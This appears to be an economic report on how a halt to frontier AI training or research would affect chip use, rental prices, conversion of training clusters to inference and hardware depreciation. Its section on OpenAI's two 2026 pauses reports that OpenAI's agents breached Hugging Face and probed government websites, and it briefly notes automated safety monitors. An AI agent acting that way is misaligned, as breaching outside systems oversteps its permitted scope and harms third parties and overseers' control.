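For a narrow halt, the share of computing used for final runs matters most, and that share depends as much on which runs the law bans as on the data. Denain and Wu count only models that companies released, but a low compute limit would also cover large experiments and unreleased models. If the banned runs made up half of research computing, a narrow halt would displace about 15% of the world's capacity instead of 4%. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which sets a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and restricts research, would displace a share much closer to that of a research halt.

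### Why the line between training and inference is blurred

Reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model, because the model has to write out its attempts before the training software can adjust it. Denain and Wu therefore assume that chips reach a lower fraction of their peak speed in reinforcement learning than in pretraining.

Some other research computing is also inference, because researchers use finished models as assistants. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, models that write and test software with little supervision, has recently doubled about every month when valued at the prices customers pay. EconoTimes reported that AI-driven research and development used about 12% of Anthropic's research computing in one week in July.

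The amount of computing a law displaced would therefore depend heavily on how it defined research. A ban on all computing meant to improve models would put the full 29% at risk. A ban on only the step that changes a model's parameters would displace much less, because developers could keep generating training data and running agents.

The annual figures are also averages over machines that switch between tasks. Forlini describes software Anthropic has built to assign work to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips across several clouds. A lab with such a system can use a cluster for research one day and to serve customers the next. It has less flexibility with the chips that cloud companies use to host its models, because it may not control them. A halt would therefore leave most labs with spare capacity across their whole fleet, as well as some large training clusters without their main use.

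### Capacity still under construction

The industry has grown much larger since the December 2025 figures. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped TPUs equal to about 2 million H100s, more than the median estimate for any single lab nine months earlier. Josh You of Epoch AI reported in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent more than 20 times as much on computing and infrastructure in that quarter as in all of 2023. SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents available by the middle of 2026, even after its parent company rented a whole data center to Anthropic.

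The labs' share of the world's chips is probably rising as well. Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to roughly quadruple their computing power in 2026, and the world total to triple. The two companies had about 18% of running capacity at the end of 2025. At those rates, they would have 24% a year later and would take more than a quarter of the chips added that year. New capacity is therefore more exposed to a halt than existing capacity. The same growth rates would give the two companies about 80% of the world's AI computing power within five years, though Epoch doubts that chip production and investment could keep up for that long.

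Growing customer demand, by contrast, lowers the share of computing used for research. At OpenAI, research fell from about three-quarters of cloud spending in 2024 to half in 2025, and it could fall further. If the research share inside the five labs dropped to 40%, a research halt would displace about 21% of the world's computing, assuming the labs still held their December 2025 shares of the total.

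But some of the capacity planned for customers also depends on further training. The owner of a data center due to open in 2028 may be counting on demand for models that nobody has trained yet. If a halt stopped those models from being developed, customers might want less inference capacity than the owner planned for, but the 29% estimate treats that capacity as unaffected.

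## Could training clusters do other paid work?

If a halt freed chips from research, their owners could have most of them working for customers within weeks, because finished models run on the same accelerators that trained them. The chips' earnings are much less certain. Research uses about 29% of the world's AI computing, so moving all of it to other work would increase the capacity for that work by about 41% (29 ÷ 71). If customers did not want that much more computing, prices would fall for everyone who rents out chips, including companies that have never trained a model.

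### What inference needs from the hardware

Inference has two stages. In prefill, the chips process the whole request at once, and arithmetic speed is the limit. In decoding, they write the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, rereading the model's parameters from memory for each one. The limit is then usually memory bandwidth, or how fast a chip can read its own memory. Training is more like prefill because it processes large amounts of text in parallel.

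Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) considers Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes and the rack has 13,400 gigabytes of fast memory, so the model fits on one rack. The rack reads the parameters once to produce the next token for every user it is serving, which takes about 0.9 milliseconds. With requests of 8,000 tokens, adding users therefore barely slows the rack until there are about 870 of them, when arithmetic becomes the limit. With requests of 25,000 tokens, the rack reaches the limit at about 130 users.

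A training cluster of 100,000 such chips would operate as about 1,400 separate racks, each running its own copy of the model. The links inside each rack would be as useful as before, but the expensive network between racks would carry much less traffic.

That network would be more useful in older clusters. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, and loading Kimi K2.6 leaves 140 gigabytes free. That space is needed for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. Epoch AI estimates that an 8,000-token request takes about 280 megabytes of cache, so the server could handle about 500 users at once. A coding session of 128,000 tokens needs 16 times as much, so only about 30 would fit. To fit more, an owner could spread the model over several servers, but those servers would need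 fast links between them.

AI agents also use the network heavily. They return to the same documents and code many times, so an operator avoids a lot of repeated computation by keeping the KV cache and moving it to whichever machine needs it next. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that serving agents depends on efficient transfers between machines and on several tiers of memory. Part of a training cluster's network would therefore still earn money, especially if the use of agents keeps growing.

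| | Training | Inference | After conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Usually the limit | The limit in prefill | Fully useful |
| Memory | Less often the limit | The limit in decoding | Older chips fill up on long tasks |
| Network | Joins thousands of chips into one machine | Joins one rack or a few servers | Links between racks partly idle |
| Location | Anywhere with power | Almost anywhere for text | Needs good internet connections |
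| Reliability | One failure can interrupt the whole run | One failure affects few users, but service must be continuous | May need more backup power |

H100-equivalents compare chips by arithmetic performance, so they can mislead about what a converted cluster could do. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposed an index that also includes memory and communication between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that, by this measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6 times. Recent chips have evidently improved more at inference than at arithmetic. A cluster of older chips would therefore add less to inference supply than its H100-equivalent count suggests, and a cluster of the newest chips would add more.

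### What conversion would cost

The network between servers typically makes up 10% to 20% of a training cluster's hardware cost. For the $310 million cluster of 10,000 H100s in the first section's example, that is $31–62 million of equipment. Inference would still use some of it, as well as the accelerators, their memory, the cooling and the power supply.

Owners have published little about the cost of switching a cluster to inference. Most of the work is installing software that serves the model, connecting it to customers' requests and testing it. Lost time could cost more than the work. If the 10,000 H100s could rent for $2 an hour each, two weeks out of service would cost $6.7 million, so the $10 million assumed in the earlier example seems reasonable.

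Remote training clusters could still run AI models for many distant customers. A signal takes about 20 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometers through optical fiber and back, while a model writing 35 tokens a second takes almost half a minute to produce a 1,000-token answer. Few people would notice the extra delay, and it would not affect an agent working for an hour. Distance matters more for voice calls and for choosing advertisements while a page loads, and some customers must keep their data in a particular country.

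Running a converted cluster reliably enough for customers could cost more. A lab can restart a training run from its last saved copy after a power cut, so it may accept a site with little backup power, but a company selling a service to hospitals or banks cannot. Customers also use AI more at some hours than at others, whereas a training run keeps its chips busy day and night. Converted chips will therefore sit idle for part of each day unless the owner can sell night-time capacity for work that can wait.

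Specialized chips are a more serious long-term problem. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips handle both training and inference, but most outside customers have written their software for Nvidia's chips and would have to adapt it. Chipmakers are also designing accelerators specifically for inference. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) cites Nvidia's Rubin CPX as an early example and argues that different kinds of agents need such different mixtures of arithmetic, memory and networking that no single design suits them all. As competing chips become more specialized, a general-purpose training cluster will earn less from inference.

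xAI, now part of SpaceX, built its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis to train its own models. In 2026 it rented the whole site, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, along with part of the neighboring Colossus 2. Epoch AI puts the price at up to $15 billion a year. Spread over Colossus 1 alone, that would be $5.70 an hour for each H100-equivalent. The true rate is lower because the price includes part of the second site, but Anthropic may still have paid a large premium. The deal shows that the owner of a training cluster can quickly find another tenant. It is weaker evidence about a halt, because Anthropic was free to use the chips for research that a halt would prohibit.

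### Work other than running chatbots and agents

A research halt would displace about 4.7 million H100-equivalents, on the central estimate for the end of 2025. Scientific computing could absorb only a small part of them. The supercomputers on the public Top500 list had a combined speed of about 22 exaflops in November 2025. At the speed per chip of Microsoft's Eagle, a system on the list with 14,400 H100s, about 570,000 H100s would match all 500 machines, which is about an eighth of the number displaced.

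Many of the chips would also be poorly suited to scientific computing. Climate models and physics simulations often need high-precision 64-bit arithmetic, which chip designers have cut back to make room for the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. Research budgets are an even tighter limit. At $2 an hour, the displaced chips would cost $82 billion a year to rent, while the US Department of Energy's program for advanced scientific computing has a budget of about $1 billion. Scientists would gladly use cheap accelerators, but their budgets are too small to keep rental prices up.

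Recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see, are a much larger market. According to Epoch AI, outsiders estimated that Meta split its AI chips about equally between recommendations and frontier AI in mid-2025. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year, so recommendations may have used up to about a million. Doubling that would absorb about a fifth of the displaced chips. Meta and Google would have a reason to try, because even a small improvement in advertising brings in a lot of money. But each doubling would probably add less than the one before. Demand from other candidates, such as video generation, robotics and biology, is harder to estimate, and a research halt might ban some of the model development they involve.

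Safety monitoring could also occupy some chips, but it would be an expense, not a source of income. OpenAI now runs automated monitors over much of its research, and they use about 20% as much computing as the inference they check, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If the five leading labs monitored everything they served to customers at that rate, the monitoring would take about 3% of the world's AI computing, or about a tenth of what a research halt would displace.

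None of these uses comes close to absorbing the surplus at current prices, so under a research halt most of the chips would have to run existing models. Under a narrow halt, labs could keep nearly all their chips busy with smaller training runs and experiments.

### Is inference short of capacity now?

In the first half of 2026, demand for computing capacity clearly exceeded supply. Epoch AI estimated that by May, rental prices for accelerators had risen by about 30% since the start of the year, although such equipment normally gets cheaper as it ages. Anthropic reduced customers' quotas at peak hours and rewarded those who used its models at other times. Tunguz's *What if we run out of capacity* quotes Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, as seeing no relief until 2028. Google joined Anthropic in renting capacity from SpaceX, although both compete with SpaceX's own models (Epoch AI).

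The shortage was worst for long tasks. Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, could produce 20 billion tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6 if every request were short. That was more than enough for all the AI text being processed at the time. With requests of 128,000 tokens, the same chips could produce only 500 million tokens a second. Epoch AI estimated that coding agents alone would need 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second if developers who used AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple and Meta.

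Agents have also changed the mix of work. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reported that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, while people used 1.4 trillion. Most of the agents' tokens were text they had already processed. Reusing that text takes little arithmetic but a lot of memory, so token counts exaggerate how much extra computing agents need.

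By the autumn, the evidence on demand for computing had become mixed. Several public indexes showed token prices falling sharply, which led Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, to question whether that demand was unlimited. But token prices can fall without chip prices falling. If a newer chip produces twice as many tokens an hour, its owner can halve the price of each token and earn as much as before. The 4.6-fold growth in capacity could therefore explain a large fall in token prices even if demand had not weakened. In November, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) still said that demand for chips exceeded supply.

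Better software could also ease scarcity. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues, 2026) examined an hour of peak traffic on a production service. About 70% of the requests were short, but long ones kept delaying them. Sending short, medium and long requests to different machines cut the number of accelerators needed by about half. If most of the industry could do the same, it would free more capacity than a research halt would, though many companies probably use some version of the method already.

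### How far would prices fall?

The answer depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which customers increase their use when the price falls by 1%. If elasticity stays constant and owners run every chip at whatever price they can get, then:

*New price ÷ old price = (1 + added supply)^(−1 ÷ elasticity)*

The price here is the rent for an hour of computing, and supply is the capacity available for work other than research. The table applies the formula to three cases. A narrow halt displaces 4% of the world's computing, which adds about 4% to the remaining supply. A research halt adds 41% if the displaced chips can compete for all other AI work. In the least favorable case, the leading labs can use their research chips only to serve their own customers. Research takes about 60% of their computing and customers 40%, so their inference capacity would grow by 150%.

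| Change in rental price | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow halt (supply up 4%) | −8% | −4% | −2% |
| Research halt, all AI work (up 41%) | −50% | −29% | −16% |
| Research halt, labs' own customers only (up 150%) | −84% | −60% | −37% |

Good estimates of the elasticity are scarce. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, who studied the market for language models in 2025, estimated it at slightly above one in the short run. If some of that response came from customers switching between models, the elasticity of the whole market would be lower. Businesses take time to build products around cheaper AI, so elasticity is probably higher over two years than over two months. With an elasticity of one, the price would fall by 29%, close to the 30% drop in income assumed for the example cluster in the first section.

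Owners' profits would fall by a larger percentage than rents, because running costs would stay the same. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and costs $0.50 an hour to run. A 29% fall in the rent cuts the owner's margin from $1.50 to $0.92, or by 39%. A 50% fall cuts it by two-thirds. In the worst case in the table, the rent would drop to $0.32, below the running cost, and owners would switch chips off until it recovered to $0.50. At that rent, customers would use twice as much inference as before the halt, but a fifth of the chips would be idle.

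With a demand elasticity of one, customers would spend the same total as before and get 41% more computing. Much of what chip owners lost would then go to their customers. With an elasticity of two, total spending would rise by 19%, although owners would still earn less per chip than before.

The table probably overstates the immediate fall in price if labs are still rationing their customers. Suppose customers would buy 20% more at today's prices if it were available. Labs could then sell that extra 20% without cutting prices, and with an elasticity of one, the price would fall by 15% instead of 29%.

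### Would demand keep growing if models stopped improving?

Demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year in the spring of 2026, by Epoch AI's rough measures, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. If both trends continued through a research halt, growing demand would absorb the extra 41% in capacity in about four months. But demand may not grow nearly that fast without better models.

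Growth could continue because customers are a long way behind the technology. Fewer than half of the developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey used AI every day. Companies take years to reorganize their work around new software, and many have hardly begun to use agents. During a halt, a company could also build a product without worrying that the next model would make it obsolete. Except under a strict research halt, software companies could keep improving the tools around the models.

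However, much of the recent growth in AI revenue followed improvements in the models. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when customers wanted coding and agentic models that had not existed a year earlier. Many planned uses need a model that makes fewer mistakes than today's, and cheaper computing would not make agents reliable enough for them.

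A research halt would also stop most of the fall in the cost of AI. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) compared posted prices from 86 providers. The price of any given model fell by about 10% a year, but the price of a given level of quality fell by about 52%, because new models offered more for the money. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach a given benchmark score and found a much faster fall, about 13-fold a year since 2023. Both declines came largely from new models. Under a halt, better chips and serving software could still bring prices down, and so could a glut of computing.

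This slower progress would help chip owners by keeping the computing needed for each task at today's level, but it would hurt them because fewer new uses would become cheap enough to be worthwhile. If demand for AI work is elastic, the harm would outweigh the benefit. Cheaper tokens don't necessarily mean cheaper work, however. Zhu found that the price per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens for each task. Some of the tenfold growth in tokens therefore came from how newer models work, and a halt would end that source of growth too.

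Competition between models matters less to chip owners than to labs. If the best closed models stopped improving, cheaper rivals might catch up, and labs could no longer charge a premium. But whoever ran the rival models would still have to rent accelerators, even if smaller models needed fewer.

Use of existing models would probably keep growing for a year or two, though well short of tenfold. That could be too slow to support prices, given the capacity already on order. Suppose demand at today's prices doubled in the first year of a research halt while capacity grew 3.4-fold as planned. With an elasticity of one, rental prices would fall by 58% if all the research chips switched to inference and by 41% if none did, so most of the fall would come from construction outpacing demand. If a construction halt kept capacity flat, the same doubling of demand would raise rental prices by 42% even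 after all the research chips switched, and owners of working accelerators could earn more than before the halt.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI interrupted some of its training twice in 2026, which provides limited evidence of what a lab does with computing capacity freed from training. The first interruption came after OpenAI's own agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let workloads resume one at a time after checking them. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

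When OpenAI described these measures on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, but smaller training runs and evaluations were continuing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) confirmed that many workloads involving cybersecurity or Astra, OpenAI's next model, also remained paused until they met stricter security rules. The company was moving safety and alignment work to the new, secure systems first. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) likewise reported that OpenAI was shifting resources toward safety.

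OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in late September amid growing reports of AI agents going rogue, according to The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that this pause came after OpenAI's agents probed government websites in unexpected ways. The pause did not keep OpenAI out of the market for long. By November 17, Epoch AI had tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on Epoch's own office work (Epoch AI's *Our latest work*).

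Some of the computing clearly went to smaller training runs, safety research and the new monitoring system. OpenAI's August statement did not say how many chips the pause had affected, or whether any stood idle or were used to serve customers. It said the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research," but gave no figure for the cost. For scale, half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 870,000 H100-equivalents. Leaving them idle for two weeks would cost about $585 million at $2 an hour each. The fleet was larger by August, but only part of the research stopped.

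OpenAI already uses automated software to divide its inference capacity among the models it serves. According to OpenAI, a fault in this software once disrupted several models for about half an hour. Moving a research cluster into that pool is a bigger step, and a lab that expects to resume training in two weeks has little reason to take it. The pauses are therefore poor evidence of what would happen under a halt with no end date, when labs would have strong reason to look for customers. They do suggest that a lab has plenty of other research to do when one kind of training stops, so a halt on large runs alone would leave few chips idle.

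### China's ban on bitcoin mining

In 2021 China banned Bitcoin mining, in which miners compete to solve a mathematical puzzle. Most mining machines have no other use because their chips can do only that calculation. China had about 46% of the world's mining capacity in April, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. The government called for a crackdown in May, and provinces shut down mines through June. By July, China's recorded share was close to zero and total world capacity had fallen by about half.

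Prices of used machines dropped sharply, and Bitmain, the largest manufacturer, suspended sales of new ones. But the machines kept much of their value because owners could ship them abroad. The American share of world mining rose from about 17% in April to 35% in August, and Kazakhstan's share also grew. Total world mining had recovered by the end of the year. Some miners stayed in China and worked in secret, and by September the Cambridge researchers again attributed about a fifth of world mining to China.

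AI accelerators can do more kinds of work than cryptocurrency-mining machines without being moved, but the newest are harder to move. A mining machine weighs about 14 kilograms, draws three kilowatts and can be cooled by a fan. A rack of 72 GB200s weighs well over a ton, draws around 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, so the buyer must have a suitable building ready. Export controls already restrict where American chips can go, and under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, member countries would normally refuse sales to non-members. A halt in the United States alone would also cover far more of the industry than China's ban on cryptocurrency mining did. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

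The ban also affected prices differently than a training halt would. The bitcoin network pays out a fixed number of new coins, 6.25 about every ten minutes in 2021, and miners share them in proportion to their computing power. When half the machines shut down, each of the others earned about twice as many coins, so buyers abroad badly wanted more machines. A training halt would make displaced chips compete with those already doing other work, which would reduce what each chip earned. An owner who could move chips to a country outside the halt would avoid that drop only if companies there were free to train.

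## How fast do AI chips lose value, with and without a halt?

An AI chip loses roughly 30% of its market value in a typical year, mainly because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. A halt would add to the loss by reducing demand, but it could also slow the loss if it kept newer chips off the market.

### Book value and market value

When a company buys a chip, it spreads the cost over the chip's useful life, which is the number of years the company expects to use it. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, gives the example of a $40,000 chip. The company records an expense of $10,000 a year if it assumes a useful life of four years, but $5,000 a year if it assumes eight, so the longer estimate raises its profit even though the chip is the same. The chip's book value is the part of the cost that the company has not yet recorded as an expense.

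Under American accounting rules, depreciation is "a process of allocation, not of valuation" (Usvyatsky 2025, *Depreciation of GPUs*), so a chip's book value is not an estimate of its resale price. Economic depreciation is the actual fall in what the chip can earn or sell for. The rules allow accounting and economic depreciation to differ for years.

In 2019 Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft all spread the cost of servers over three or four years, according to theCUBE Research. Most large owners now use five or six.

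| Company | Useful life of servers | Recent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 6 years | Up from 4 in 2023 |
| Amazon | 5 or 6 years | Up from 5 to 6 in 2024; back to 5 for some servers in 2025 |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | Up from 4 to 6 in fiscal 2023 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most | Up from 5 in 2025 |
| Oracle | 5 or 6 years | Lengthened between 2022 and 2024 |
| CoreWeave | 6 years, with no resale value at the end | – |

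The figures for Meta and Microsoft come from Hudson Labs. Oracle's come from Cooper's *Hyperscaler depreciation* (2026) and Shaping Tomorrow's *AI’s Reported Profits Rest on an Accounting Guess* (2026). CoreWeave's come from Cape Fear Advisors' *The Second Contract* (2026).

Amazon shortened the estimated useful life of some of its data-center equipment in the same month that Meta lengthened its own estimate. Amazon explained in its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* that it made the change because AI had sped up the development of new technology. The shorter life added $889 million to Amazon's depreciation in the first nine months of 2025, and the company also recorded about $920 million of charges for equipment it retired early. Meta's longer life reduced its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion.

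### The dispute over useful lives

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, argued in late 2025 that AI chips last only two or three years. He estimated that the large cloud companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and he called the practice a common form of fraud. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) reached a similar conclusion, defining a chip as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its running costs, its depreciation and a return on the money invested.

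Usvyatsky rejects the charge of fraud, because a useful life is an estimate that companies may revise as they learn more. But she notes that companies chose the longer lives when their data centers mostly held ordinary processors, and kept those lives as AI chips became the majority. She expects the companies that use six years to follow Amazon. Cooper finds the current lives reasonable. A company that plans to sell its chips after three years can use a shorter life than one that will run them for six, and a company that picks too long a life will have to report a loss later.

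Other defenders point to old chips still in use. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that chips the company shipped six years earlier were running at full utilization, according to Duffy's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in November 2026 that better software keeps old hardware productive.

The critics and defenders are partly answering different questions. The critics ask whether a chip still earns enough to justify its purchase price, while the defenders ask whether it is still worth running. A six-year-old chip can easily be worth running without earning enough to justify its purchase price. The answer to the defenders' question shows whether owners would keep their chips running in a halt, while the chips' market price shows how much value the owners had left to lose.

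### Failures, rents and resale prices

AI chips rarely wear out. On Delta, an academic supercomputer, operators replaced 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s, the next generation of chip, per year. The H100 figure represents just two replacements, so the true rate could be as high as 3%. Duffy quotes a higher estimate from the data scientist David Bader, who says that about 9% of AI chips fail each year. Meta's account of training Llama 3 implies the same rate, since faulty chips and memory interrupted a cluster of 16,384 H100s 220 times in 54 days. But Zeoli (2026) explains in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that most such faults need only a restart.

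Rents have fallen much faster than chips have failed. An H100 cost more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023 and $2.75 in September 2026 on the spot market, where customers rent for short periods. Rents fell by an average of about 28% a year, but unevenly. One-year contracts dropped to $1.70 in October 2025, then rose to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Rents rose because demand grew faster than supply, although most observers had expected Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to push H100 rents down further. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier. Prices also vary a lot between sellers. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) lists on-demand offers from $2 to $12, with a median near $3.39.

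The A100 has a longer price record. Amazon first rented it out for $4.10 an hour in 2020, and it now rents for $1.02 to $1.58, a fall of about 18% a year. Zeoli estimates that power and space for one cost $0.40 an hour, so a six-year-old A100 still brings in about three times its running cost. In August 2026 CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that lasts until 2029.

A chip's resale price should fall faster than its rent, because each year the chip also has one year less of rent left to earn. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tracks resale prices using data from eBay. An A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory cost $12,000 at its launch in May 2020 and $1,900 in March 2026, an average fall of 27% a year. The older V100 fell from $10,000 to $60 in just under eight years, or 48% a year. The paper's fitted price curves drop more steeply as the chips age, but the early part of each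 curve is a guess because there are no data for the first three or four years, when few chips reach the second-hand market.

The V100's value has collapsed as the chip has reached the end of its life. Nvidia dropped it from new versions of its software in 2025, and it uses far more electricity per token than current chips. Even so, Cao and colleagues built a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s for about $32,000 and ran language models on it for a year. They found that such a cluster makes economic sense only where electricity is cheap.

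| Measure | Period | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|
| H100 spot rent | mid-2023 to September 2026 | −28% |
| A100 rent | 2020 to 2026 | −18% |
| H100 price, new to used | 2024 to March 2026 | about −24% |
| A100 resale price | May 2020 to March 2026 | −27% |
| V100 resale price | May 2018 to March 2026 | −48% |
| Price of new computing capacity | long-run trend | −30% |

The H100 price in the table falls from about $32,000 for a new chip to $18,500 for a used one. The last row comes from *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), which fitted a trend to the price of a unit of arithmetic on new data-center chips. The decline may be faster for inference. Nvidia has released a new generation every two years (Hopper in 2022, Blackwell in 2024, Vera Rubin in 2026), and each offers roughly five times the inference output of the last, according to *Photons = Tokens* (2026). If each new chip cost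 the same as its predecessor, the hardware cost per unit of inference would fall by 55% a year. New chips cost more, so the actual decline is slower.

A 30% annual fall in value therefore seems a reasonable central assumption, though it is slightly steeper than in most of the resale evidence for chips less than six years old. Burry is right that chips lose most of their value long before that age, but the claim that they are no longer worth using after two or three years is wrong, at least in a market as tight as that of 2026.

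Zeoli's account of one H100 shows why reported profits can still mislead. Suppose a company bought the chip in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and rented it out 70% of the time at spot prices. After running costs, it would have earned $32,500 in the first year, $17,800 in the second and $14,700 in the third. Over a six-year life, the company would record depreciation of $6,667 each year, so its profit would look very high at first and then shrink. By contrast, a buyer who paid the same price in October 2025 and rented the chip out at $1.70 an hour would have earned about $8,000 a year and needed five years to get the money back.

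### A worked example with $100 billion of chips

A research halt would displace about $145 billion of the four largest builders' 2026 AI investment. If servers and networking make up 65% of that, as they do in Alphabet's technical spending, they come to about $94 billion, so the sum of $100 billion is close to the real scale.

| Billions of dollars | At purchase | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
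|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book value (equal charges over six years) | 100 | 83.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Market value (falling 30% a year) | 100 | 70.0 | 49.0 | 34.3 |
| Difference | 0 | 13.3 | 17.7 | 15.7 |

The result depends heavily on the rate of decline. If the chips lost 18% of their value a year, they would be worth $55 billion after three years, slightly more than their book value, and the critics would be wrong. At 48% a year, the V100's rate over its whole life, they would be worth $14 billion.

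Now suppose the chips stand idle for a year.

| Cost of an idle year, billions of dollars | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation in the accounts | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Fall in market value | 30.0 | 21.0 | 14.7 |
| Fall in market value plus a 10% return on capital | 40.0 | 28.0 | 19.6 |

The last row is the best measure, because the owner could have earned a return by investing the money elsewhere. Working chips lose the same market value, but their rent makes up for it. In a balanced market, a year's rent after running costs roughly equals the fall in value plus the return on capital, so adding lost rent to depreciation counts the same loss twice. An idle first year costs twice as much as an idle third year, so a halt would do the most damage to owners who had just taken delivery.

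Losses from a halt might also appear in the accounts late and then all at once. Rajgopal explains that under American rules, a company compares the book value of its equipment with the total cash it expects the equipment to bring in, without discounting later years. If the expected cash is lower, the company must write the equipment down to market value. After one year, the chips in the example would still be expected to bring in about $93 billion, more than their book value of $83.3 billion, so the company would record no loss.

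Suppose a research halt then cut their earnings by 39%, which is how much owners' margins fell in the previous section when rents fell 29%. The expected cash would shrink to $57 billion, and the company would have to write the chips down to about $43 billion. It would report a loss of $41 billion, but the halt would have caused only $27 billion of that. The other $14 billion would be ordinary loss of value that the company had not yet recorded. Companies usually apply the test to whole groups of equipment, so the loss could go unrecorded for a while if the rest of the group was profitable.

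### Why an idle chip costs so much

Most of the cost of running AI models comes from owning the equipment. Kingsley (2026), in *Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads*, estimates that capital makes up 87.3% of the cost and electricity 3.7%, with labor, software and water making up the rest. The estimate is for a one-megawatt site with 720 accelerators, whose equipment and building cost $51.8 million. The owner must recover $16.7 million of that a year, compared with running costs of $2.4 million a year.

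Some of the assumptions raise the capital share. Kingsley estimated the price of a rack ($3.9 million) without a supplier's quote, and the result depends mostly on that price. The model uses an 11% cost of capital and a four-year life, apparently for the building as well as the chips. It also lists a 15% resale value, but the annual figure matches a calculation that omits it. Spreading the cost of the chips and network over six years and the building over 20 would lower the capital share to about 82%.

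A separate estimate, in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Even if the owner had ten years to recover the $38 billion at 11%, capital would make up 88% of the yearly cost. The 87% figure is therefore about right, despite its rough inputs.

Switching off a chip saves its owner the electricity and perhaps some labor, but the owner still owes interest on any loan and the chip still loses value as newer ones arrive. Chips seldom wear out, so resting them preserves very little, and owners have a strong reason to keep them running even at very low rents. Cape Fear Advisors observe that any rent above the cost of running an installed rack is better than switching it off. At today's rents of about $1.30 an hour, an owner would keep an A100 on until its rent had fallen by roughly 70%. Most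 of the loss from a halt would therefore come from low rents, and chips would sit idle on a wide scale only in the worst cases or where the law required it.

Some data-center capacity sits idle even without a halt. Kingsley assumes that 15% of a site's capacity has no work scheduled and that the operator holds back 12% of the remainder for sudden bursts of demand. Only idle capacity beyond this should count as an effect of a halt.

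### Two opposite effects of a halt

A halt would lower the value of chips by removing some of the demand for them. It could also raise their value by slowing the arrival of better ones. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) expresses the second idea in a formula:

*Yearly depreciation = basic wear + (a constant × speed of the frontier) + (a constant × distance behind the leader)*

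The formula describes the AI capability of competing companies, not just their chips, but the same reasoning applies to chips. If the best chip on sale stopped improving, an older chip would lose value only through wear and its shrinking remaining life. At a 10% discount rate, a chip that earns a steady rent over an eight-year life would lose about 9% of its value in the first year instead of 30%, and would keep 71% after three years instead of 34%.

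A narrow halt would have little of either effect, because it would displace only about 4% of the world's computing and chipmakers would keep selling new generations to everyone else.

A research halt would cause the full loss of demand but only modestly slow obsolescence. Chipmakers could still launch better chips, though weaker sales might lead them to invest less in new designs. New models can make old chips less attractive, but under a halt existing models would stay the same, so chips that run them well today would continue to do so. The gap in rental prices between Nvidia's B200 and its older H200 narrowed to $0.28 an hour in November 2025, then widened to about $1.80 after new coding models came out in 2026.

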